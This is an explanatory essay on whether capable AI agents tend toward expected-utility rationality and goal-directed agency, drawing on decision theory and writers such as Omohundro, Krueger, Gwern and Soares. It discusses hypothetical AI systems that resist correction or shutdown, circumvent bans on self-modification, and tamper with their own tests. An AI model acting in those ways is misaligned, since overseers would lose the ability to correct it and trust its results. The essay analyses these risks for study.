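# Whether advanced AI agents must have human-like rationality and agency

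## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that acts to bring about some result, rather than only classifying, predicting or calculating. Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI rest on three assumptions: that a sufficiently capable system will be an agent, that it will choose among its options as decision theory (the mathematical study of choice) prescribes, and that people can predict its behavior by considering what an intelligent person would do in its place. These assumptions lead to the worry that an agent with almost any goal has a use for money, computing power and its own continued operation, and so may resist people who try to correct it or switch it off. Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, starts from some version of these assumptions.

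The idea that advanced AI agents must have human-like rationality and agency combines three separate questions. Must a very capable system be an agent at all? Must a capable agent be rational in the sense of decision theory? Must its agency or rationality resemble a human's?

An agent here is a system whose behaviour people can usefully explain by saying that it chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. "Human-like" is vague until we say which similarity we mean. A system might reason with the same shortcuts and errors as people, have motives and plans structured like theirs, or share their concepts and concerns, and any of these could be true without the others.

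Four familiar systems give four different sets of answers.

A chess engine is an agent, though only when playing chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2025) recount in *Agency in Humans and AI* that its developers argued it played better as they removed human input. AlphaZero chooses moves partly by using a learned estimate of how good each position is, which comes close to what decision theory prescribes, but very little about it is human-like.

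A language model that answers one question and stops is nearly the reverse of the chess engine, because it resembles a person in a way the engine does not but is the weaker candidate for an agent. Such models learn from human writing, and Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, describes them as built "in our image". Chai and Railton doubt that the early versions of ChatGPT had much agency, since they only reacted to prompts.

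A company signs contracts and plans years ahead, and outsiders predict what it will do by considering its goals. It is made up of people, but none of them needs to have the whole plan in mind. Its preferences may also be inconsistent even when each member's are sensible. If three directors rank plans A, B and C differently, majority votes can put A over B, B over C and C over A, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

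A person is an agent and human-like by definition, and often falls short of the decision-theoretic standard.

### Rationality as a norm, and rationality as people have it

The standard in question is expected utility theory. It assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, with each one weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome:

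EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over every outcome o

A rational agent, on this theory, picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of someone who is about to take a long walk and has to decide about an umbrella:

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
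| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 (encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (free), the order of preference would be the same. But taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities must therefore represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Doubling all of them, or adding ten to each, would not change the choice.

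Maximising expected utility doesn't restrict what an agent cares about. Utility in the modern sense measures preferences, which need not be for pleasure or self-interest, so someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners can still maximise expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities either. If its preferences satisfy a few axioms, it chooses as if it had calculated them.

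Expected utility theory is a theory of how agents should choose. It makes faulty predictions about how people actually choose in many real situations, but this doesn't settle whether they should follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the rationality of choosing means to one's ends. It also lists four challenges to the theory as a norm: infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

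Human rationality differs from that of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economics, who has complete information about the available options, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing this ideal with what he called bounded rationality, the kind that organisms can manage with the information and computing capacity they actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the research that followed.

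People depart from the ideal partly because of bias. Many psychologists hold that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, although the evidence is mixed, and Yechiam and colleagues report experiments with small stakes in which participants showed no such aversion. People also depart from the ideal for reasons other than bias. Expected utility theory presumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already believes. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. People also often act without calculating, as when drivers change gear out of habit. They pick up most of their knowledge, skills and goals from one another, as Chai and Railton stress, and they regulate their conduct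 by shared norms.

AI theory adopted the idea of an ideally rational agent. Ward notes that economic and game-theoretic models of agents concern rational agents that choose actions to maximise utility. The *expected utility* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, follows the same usage. By that standard, humans "often deviate from rationality".

The statement that AI will have "human-like rationality" is ambiguous. It may mean that AI will meet the standard economists once used to model people, which few if any people meet, or that AI will show the human mixture of shortcuts, habits and norms. Evidence for one reading will often be evidence against the other. AI may also fit neither reading. Any physical machine has finite time and memory, so it too will fall short of the ideal, but not necessarily in the same ways people do.

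### What makes something an agent

Philosophers and AI researchers have at least four accounts of agency. The main disagreement is over whether a system's behaviour is enough to make it an agent, or whether its internal workings must also meet some condition.

The most common account of agency in philosophy is modelled on human intentional action. Someone wants to catch the six o'clock train, believes that leaving now will get them there, forms the intention to leave, and leaves. Leaving is an action because those mental states caused it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard theory. In the 1960s, Donald Davidson explained action using only beliefs and desires; Michael Bratman and others later argued that intentions are a separate ingredient, with their own role in long-term planning. Philosophers have found it hard to say what "in the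 right way" means. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to rid himself of the man on his rope by loosening his grip, and whose intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His intention caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go on purpose. Most defenders of the theory are realists about mental states, so for them an AI system has this kind of agency only if it contains states with the right content, and it is far from obvious that any does. Harry Frankfurt argued that people are special because they have desires about their desires, like a smoker who wants not to want cigarettes, and a system could have beliefs, desires and intentions without having desires of this kind.

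Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, drops the separate test of inner states. He describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses its physical constitution and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores its constitution and assumes it will behave as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. A player who expects a chess computer to leave a knight alone, because taking it would lose a rook later, has adopted the intentional stance. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense.

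Dennett does not count everything as an agent. One could explain why a lectern stays where it is by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but he replies that this adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do. He also denies that agency is in the eye of the beholder. Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss a real pattern: many different finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order for shares, with the same effect on the market. His method starts from perfect rationality and revises downward, because "No one is perfectly rational", so an agent in his sense is roughly rational but may be far from maximising expected utility. The step of attributing desires is harder to apply to AI. An observer can guess what an animal ought to want (food, comfort, survival),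 but it is much less clear what a neural network ought to want, since it is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings that training produced and no person chose.

A third account makes agency depend on an internal process of search or planning. The system generates possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one that scores best. On this account, systems that behave alike can differ in agency. A chess program that plays an opening from a stored table may make the same ten moves as one that searches through continuations, but only the searching program plans. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, define a related concept, functional agency, which comes in degrees. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation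 changes. A thermostat does not qualify, because its response to temperature is fixed. An autonomous car does, because it has a model of how steering and braking change its position. In their classification, a bare language model has only correlations between prompts and responses, whereas a person can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. It is hard for accounts of this kind to specify what counts as representing a goal or a plan, because it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain or a neural network represents explicitly.

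Other theorists define agency in biological terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent is a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its own exchanges with them and maintains itself through metabolism. Its basic goal is to continue existing, and it needs no mental representation of that goal. Bacteria are agents by this definition, but present AI systems are not, however capable they are. Some writers conclude that only living systems are agents.

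Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile across seven capacities rather than look for a single definition. The capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy, and each comes in degrees. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room both have low levels of these capacities, but in different proportions. If that is right, it will often be better to ask which of these capacities something has, and how much, than whether it is an agent.

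### From a trained model to an "AI agent"

In AI engineering, a policy is a rule that takes in what a system observes and returns what it does next. The thermostat's policy is a single comparison, while the autonomous car's policy draws on a running estimate of where the car is and how it is moving. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure shapes the policy, rather than developers writing it by hand. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

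Ward cautions that the trained system may not take on the reward function as its goal, so we can't conclude from its training that it wants reward, or whatever the reward stood for. Suppose every training maze has its prize in the north-east corner. Heading for the prize and heading north-east would earn the same reward throughout training. Only a maze with the prize somewhere else would show which policy the system had learned.

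A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. They then typically use reinforcement learning to make its answers suit human preferences. The trained model takes in text and returns text. To turn it into what the industry sells as an AI agent, developers run it in a loop of ordinary software. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model's output specifies a tool and what to do with it. The software carries out that instruction, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again, until the output marks the task as finished or a person steps in. In Chai and Railton's example, a user asks for a cinema ticket, and the system looks up showtimes and reviews, considers what the user has liked before, and buys the ticket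 without an instruction for each step. Coding agents such as Claude Code are among the most commercially mature of these systems.

Calling an AI system an "agent" does not by itself show that it has human-like agency. Miehling and colleagues observe that AI researchers use the word much more loosely than people who study human behaviour. Under their own definition, an agent is free to choose only how it pursues a goal, and the goal itself comes from outside. It is also hard to say which part of a system is the agent. The same model, with the same numerical settings, can answer a single question in a chat window or work through a long task inside a loop, so agency may belong more to the whole system than to the model.

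### Five positions

The debate includes five positions, some of which are compatible. For instance, a person could hold both that capability leads to agency and that this agency will be quite unlike ours.

- Capable agents approach expected utility maximisation, because an agent that chooses in any other way can end up worse off by its own standards.
- Capability brings agency with it, because whatever makes a system good at difficult, open-ended tasks also makes it pursue goals.
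- High capability does not require agency, because a system can predict, design and answer questions extremely well without goals of its own.
- AI agents can have a form of agency unlike the human one, with different motives, different boundaries between one agent and the next, or a different internal organisation.
- AI agency will be, or must be, human-like, either because AI systems learn from human data or because agency itself requires something that humans have.

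## The view that capable agents approach expected utility maximisation

People who expect capable agents to approach expected utility maximisation argue that an agent that chooses in any other way will waste things it values, and that whatever makes an agent more capable will also tend to stop the waste. They don't usually imagine that anyone will program an AI to calculate expected utilities. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the argument into the debate over AI risk. Both drew on the foundations of economics, particularly a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

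### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is $1 million for certain. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and L ~ M if it is indifferent between them. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives the agent L with probability p and N otherwise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the four axioms in words, and the right-hand column gives a standard version in symbols:

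| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both |
| Transitivity | Its preferences contain no cycles. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | Small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference. | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Blending each of two lotteries, to an equal degree, with some other lottery leaves the agent's ranking of them as it was. | L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0 |

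Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome ω a number, such that:

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω) × u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) × u(ω), summed over every outcome

Here L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. The only other functions that work have the form au + b, where a > 0.

An agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences between lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing. We can set the utility of $5 million at 1 and of nothing at 0. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between $1 million for certain and some chance of winning $5 million and otherwise nothing. If that chance is 80%, the utility of $1 million is 0.8. Independence then means we can replace $1 million in any larger lottery with an 80% chance of $5 million. Every lottery over the three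 prizes therefore reduces to a single chance of winning $5 million, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance.

The result applies to agents that satisfy the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not show that any actual agent does, or that such an agent stores the function u anywhere inside it. They also took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage, and later Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, extended the theory to cases like a horse race, where nobody knows the true probabilities and the agent has to form its own.

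So the theorem alone gives no reason to expect that an AI will maximise expected utility. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) conceded that it is hard to argue that a system that evolved in some complicated way must obey a list of axioms. He thought it much more convincing to argue that the system will be worse off if it doesn't.

### What incoherent preferences cost

Suppose an agent's preferences break transitivity because it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also prefers more money to less, but would pay a cent to swap any of these options for one it prefers. It owns A, and a trader offers it three swaps.

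1. The agent gives up A and one cent for C, because it prefers C to A.
2. It gives up C and one cent for B, because it prefers B to C.
3. It gives up B and one cent for A, because it prefers A to B.

The agent owns A again and has three cents less. After a hundred rounds of this cycle, which is called a money pump, it has lost $3 and still prefers to make the next swap. If it had refused every offer, it would own the same item and still have the $3.

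Yudkowsky works through a similar case with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He says the agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have done strictly better. The cent can stand for anything the agent could have used elsewhere, such as the time it spent trading. The argument doesn't determine which item the agent should like best, since any of the six strict rankings of A, B and C would have protected its money.

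Yudkowsky argues for independence using a slightly adapted version of the Allais paradox, an experiment on choice under risk. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. On the scale above, where $5 million has utility 1, the first preference requires $1 million to have a utility above 0.9. The second requires half of that utility to be below 0.45, so the utility would also have to be below 0.9, which is impossible.

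To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that can be set to a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. It starts on the certain million. Someone will toss a coin, and the player gets nothing on heads and whatever the switch is set to on tails. Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million and would pay a cent to move the switch and have a 45% chance of $5 million instead. If the coin lands tails, the player pays another cent to move the switch back, because they now prefer the certain million. Leaving the switch alone would have given the same gamble and saved two cents. The player loses only if they fail to foresee the second payment, or foresee it and make the first anyway.

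Similar arguments apply to beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, at a price of one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

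A less obvious error leads to the same result. Suppose an agent prices a $1 ticket on one event at $0.60 and a $1 ticket on both that event and a second one at $0.20. It also prices a $1 ticket on the second event at $0.70, with a refund if the first doesn't happen. Given the other two prices, the ticket on both events should be 0.60 × 0.70 = $0.42. Someone who buys ten tickets on both events from the agent and sells it ten of each of the others will make $4 if the first event doesn't happen and $1 if it does, regardless of the second.

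Yudkowsky's other main example shows how trying to avoid waste leads to quantitative tradeoffs. Robert runs a hospital and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant but not the machine, he misses a chance to save two more lives and have $900,000 left for other patients. Once he can't save more lives by reallocating the money, his choices look like those of someone who has set a consistent price on a life, apart from complications about options too large for his budget. He needn't have a price in mind, since he may have just moved money around until he could see no way to save anyone else.

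Yudkowsky admits that these are illustrations and that the real proofs are harder. He cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, under which any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting beliefs or is strictly worse than a rule that does. He is persuaded by the number of separate theorems that lead to probabilities and utilities, and he knows of no rival to expected utility with comparable support.

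### Why a capable agent might repair itself

An agent can be vulnerable to a money pump for years without meeting anyone who offers the trades. In his March 2008 talk "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would fix such vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Such a system could change its own software. A better learning method would help with everything it did afterwards, so the benefit could be very large, but a change that accidentally altered its goal would do damage for just as long. A system that can foresee both effects has reason to study itself carefully before changing anything, and to state its goals clearly so that later versions keep them.

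An agent with several goals also has to weigh them against each other. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide which to play now, and a utility function is a way to record that trade-off.

The system will also look for what Omohundro calls vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up its space, time, matter or energy with no benefit by its own standards. Examples include circular preferences and a willingness to accept bets that are sure to lose. Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours a day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit if birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, but it only acts on situations that actually arise. Markets have the same limitation, because competitors exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for weaknesses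 that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro concluded that as it removes them, its behaviour will approach that of the rational agent of economics.

He doubted that developers could prevent this by forbidding self-modification. A system with no access to its own code might build other programs to do the improved computations, or write a new layer of software on top of its existing code and modify the new layer.

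Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes an agent that chooses as if it had a utility function. Omohundro goes further and expects the system to write one down and protect it, because an explicit goal is easier to preserve through self-modification. That reason is a claim about engineering and doesn't follow from the axioms. He adds that the system will remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. An agent may reasonably leave a flaw in place if finding it would take more computing power than the flaw will waste.

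In reply to the objection that coherence takes too much computation, Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But he argues in his Arbital article that people may be unable to tell a very capable AI from a perfectly coherent one. If an AI is much better than we are at getting what it wants, it has probably already found and fixed any circular preferences we could point to. Any that remain are likely to be too hard for it to find, and we won't find them either, so to us it will look like an agent with consistent preferences. A weak chess player is in the same position with a strong engine. The engine makes mistakes, but the weak player would be foolish to plan around any particular one.

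This argument justifies a way of predicting the agent but gives little information about how the agent works. Another AI of equal ability might find and exploit the agent's inconsistencies. The argument also assumes that the agent is better than people at everything relevant. If a system surpasses people at some tasks but makes obvious blunders at others, people can see its incoherence.

### Three claims of different strength

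The case for expected utility maximisation combines three claims, and each requires more than the one before it:

- incoherence has costs;
- training and self-modification remove those costs;
- the process ends in an expected utility maximiser.

Money pumps and Dutch books are good evidence that an agent can lose by being incoherent. How much it loses depends on the situations it encounters, since an agent with circular preferences loses nothing if nobody offers it the trades that would exploit them.

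In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace lists four conditions for an agent to remove the costs of inconsistent preferences by changing itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in the logical relations among thousands of preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be big enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because every step was an improvement. It must also be able to change its own preferences. Grace concludes that agents face some pressure towards coherence, but that for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter.

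Developers and competitors can also push agents towards maximising expected utility from outside. Levine suggests that competition may select for agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way, because the others end up poorer. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, builds in an explicit objective through its reward. But such training resembles the bird's evolution more than Omohundro's self-inspecting machine, because it corrects inconsistencies that lower the score during training and may leave others in place.

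Grace also considers an agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. The easiest way for it to become coherent is to settle on a figure such as twelve, so it will probably want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that goes through three chief executives with different plans, each of whom undoes the last one's work. If she is right, becoming more coherent will usually make an agent pursue its existing goals more effectively, and will rarely give it strange new ones.

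The pressure would produce an expected utility maximiser only if it enforced all four axioms and continued until no violation was left. Critics deny that it enforces completeness, and some also doubt that calling an agent a utility maximiser rules out any behaviour. Even if those objections fail, no physical machine could reach the ideal, because exact maximisation, as Levine notes, means comparing an exponentially large number of possible futures. The defensible claim is that capable agents get closer to the ideal without reaching it.

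### Convergent rationality

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger names the general thesis and asks whether systems that become more intelligent also tend to become more rational, meaning that they choose actions for their consequences. He observes that Omohundro's argument assumes a system that is already rational enough to examine itself and act on what it finds. The convergent rationality thesis also covers systems that start without that ability.

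Krueger's test case is a program that learns to sort images into categories as accurately as possible. Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible predictions will sometimes be wrong. But if the program could replace the test images with images from a single category, it could score 100%. An agent that cared only about the consequences for its accuracy would do this if it got the chance. In his experience, ordinary learning programs don't. On a strong version of the thesis, such a program would eventually start to tamper with its test if it had enough capacity and was under enough pressure to improve. Similarly, an agent that followed fixed rules of conduct would drift towards judging actions only by their results.

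Krueger suspects the strong version is wrong. He thinks imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but there may be limits they can't cross by self-improvement. He compares this to repeatedly adding one to a finite number, which gives larger and larger numbers but never reaches infinity. An agent might have to start with a certain kind of rationality to endorse it.

He also thinks developers can choose how rational an agent is. They can build one that ignores the distant future, or give it a flawed model of its surroundings and no way to correct it. But such restrictions may not hold. One reply to Krueger's post quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated robot whose control program had no memory. Its developers believed that it sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. If so, the robot learned a way around a limit in its design during training, though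 it was still far from an expected utility maximiser.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, summarised the thesis as saying that AI systems "must" become more rational as they become more capable. Krueger objected that this was too strong and preferred to say that unlimited increases in capability drive an unlimited increase in rationality. His wording describes a pressure that rises with capability and that a developer could in principle resist. It is still a bold statement because it sets no ceiling on rationality, and Krueger himself suspects there is one. Grace's claim that the pressure exists but is of unknown strength is easier to defend. Krueger also separates the thesis from the prediction that people will deliberately build goal-directed agents, which he considers the larger source of risk.

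Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, answered that the thesis matters even if it is unlikely. He argued that if it has even a 1% chance of being true, a safety plan that depends on it being false needs strong evidence. Krueger agreed with the main point, but thought research should aim to reduce risk as fast as possible, which can mean working on methods that offer no such assurance.

### People as the agents that fall short

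*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* reports that many machine learning researchers dismiss the thesis as confused, partly because they think it projects human traits onto machines. They may be partly right about whether AI systems will have goals at all. But the thesis predicts a rationality that differs from the human kind. Omohundro thought classical economic theory would describe AI systems much better than it describes people, and called it ironic that economists named their rational agent *homo economicus*. Most of Yudkowsky's examples of incoherence also come from people. The subjects in the Allais experiment have preferences that no utility function can represent. The story of Robert comes from an experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), in which most subjects became angry that he would even weigh a child's life against money.

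Omohundro calls the tendencies he expects in AI systems "drives", by analogy with human ones, and describes a badly designed chess robot as "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot resembles a sociopath in what it pursues, such as its own survival and more resources, but it would be far more consistent in its choices than any sociopath.

Omohundro attributes human irrationality to the limits of evolution, claiming that people choose badly only in situations that seldom arose in the human past. He makes this sweeping generalisation without going through the cases. Krueger takes human irrationality as evidence against the thesis, because one might expect people to be more rational if rational agents had a large advantage. He also thinks the complexity of the real world considerably weakens the argument for the thesis. Omohundro's defenders can reply that people have never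 been able to rewrite their own minds, so the strongest pressure he describes has never acted on them. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the most capable agents anyone has observed can't serve as evidence for the thesis. Krueger adds that an AI could share many human biases and still outcompete people by a wide margin.

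## The view that capability brings agency with it

Coherence arguments are about what a system's preferences will be like as it becomes more capable. Because they assume the system already has preferences, they leave open whether very capable systems will be agents at all. People who expect such systems to be agents give four main reasons: customers will pay more for agents, hard tasks require persistence, training rewards whatever gets results, and general intelligence includes agency by definition.

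An argument that capability brings agency might show that a highly capable system has to be an agent, that it probably will be one, or only that companies will want to build it that way. How long the system's goal lasts also matters. A coding agent that works around every obstacle until a program runs, and then stops, has a goal that lasts for one task. Another system might pursue the same goal across all its tasks, even after its users have asked for something else. The worry that AI will resist correction is mostly about these lasting goals, although a system could also resist interruption during a single task.

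### Why customers prefer agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI would by default be a tool, like Google Maps. A tool works out which action would score best and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that tools will lose to agents because agents are more useful and become more intelligent.

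Gwern's economic argument is partly about speed. If an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better AI needs only one minute, removing the person halves the time. If the AI needs one second, the person accounts for 60 of the 61 seconds. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can never save more time than that step takes. The incentive to remove people therefore grows as AI improves, and a firm may accept an AI that is worse in other respects. He thinks high-frequency trading firms have already reached this point, since none could make a profit with many people checking its orders.

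People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

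He also argues that customers never really wanted advice, since someone who asks for directions wants to get somewhere. He grants that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

AI companies have behaved much as he predicted. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. *Aren't AIs just tools?* lists similar announcements from Microsoft, xAI and Google. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Collier, a severe critic of the book, agrees in *More Was Possible* (2025) that every major AI lab explicitly aims to build systems that form goals and carry out long-term plans.

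This is strong evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that capability requires agency, since a company can sell the same model as an adviser and as an agent. Customers also pay for agents that pursue their customers' goals. A bank gains nothing from a trading program with goals of its own, and it can stop approving each order while still limiting what the program may buy and how much. So the economic argument is mainly a reason to expect agency limited to a task, though the limit may be loose if the task is as broad as running a business for ten years.

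### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can. Its best option can't be worse than the best option on a shorter list:

best score available to an agent ≥ best score available to a tool

He adds two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. He admits that even then the agent and the tool might tie. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers may find it easier to train a good tool. It doesn't limit how capable tools can be, because a tool could be worse than the best agent and still far better than any person.

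So his argument depends mostly on his evidence that agents will perform better, which comes largely from the deep learning research of the 2010s. Learning systems often improve when they can choose what to learn from. For example, a program might have to find an alloy's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, using experiments that each reveal only whether a sample melted at one temperature. If it picks temperatures at random, it will need roughly a thousand experiments to get within about a degree. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it will need ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε when the examples are random, but only to log(1/ε) when the learner chooses them.

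Choosing its own actions helps a system learn even more when success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. It has to try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern concedes that systems that choose their own actions are harder to build and can take far more computation to train, but expects their advantage to grow as tasks get harder.

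Gwern uses "action" very broadly, however. It covers a neural network giving more weight to some words in a sentence than to others, which few people would call agency. The program that chooses the next melting experiment is an agent in a small way, but it controls only a temperature. Language models also acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text they didn't choose. Gwern can reply that agents wrote the text. He considered agent-like planning inside a tool a mostly theoretical possibility until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. But being able to imitate an agent with any goal doesn't mean a model has a goal of its own.

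His argument implies that systems that have to gather their own information are likely to have some agency, but usually with a narrow goal, such as reducing their uncertainty.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on a related idea, describes an AI tool whose user wants the best plan for achieving a goal. A good plan uses all the user's resources efficiently, including the AI itself. So even a tool that wants nothing could recommend being made into an agent, though the user would still have to agree.

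### Hard tasks and "wanting"

Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that language models' not seeming to want anything and their being bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, were more or less the same fact. He was replying to people who said in 2023 that the models had become impressive without seeming to want anything, and that those who had predicted agents should change their minds. He says an AI wants an outcome, "in the behaviorist sense", if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

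The book applies the same idea to the chess engine Stockfish. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's explanation that Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps, exploits openings and ends up winning. None of this requires human feelings. Soares thinks the details of human emotion are probably incidental and won't recur in AI, even if persistence does.

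A software project shows why persistence might be unavoidable. A shop asks an AI agent to move five years of orders into a new database over a weekend without losing any. The import crashes because the oldest orders store dates in a different format, so the agent writes a converter and starts again. Then the totals disagree, and the agent finds that the old system counted some refunds twice. On Saturday night the server runs out of space, and the agent compresses the files it has finished with.

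The shop's instructions mentioned none of these problems, and nobody could have listed them all. If any of five things might happen at each of twenty points in the project, a complete plan would need 5²⁰ branches, or about 95 trillion. It is much easier to look at what has happened and work out again how to finish. The agent steers towards a complete database whichever problems turn up, which is what Soares means by wanting one.

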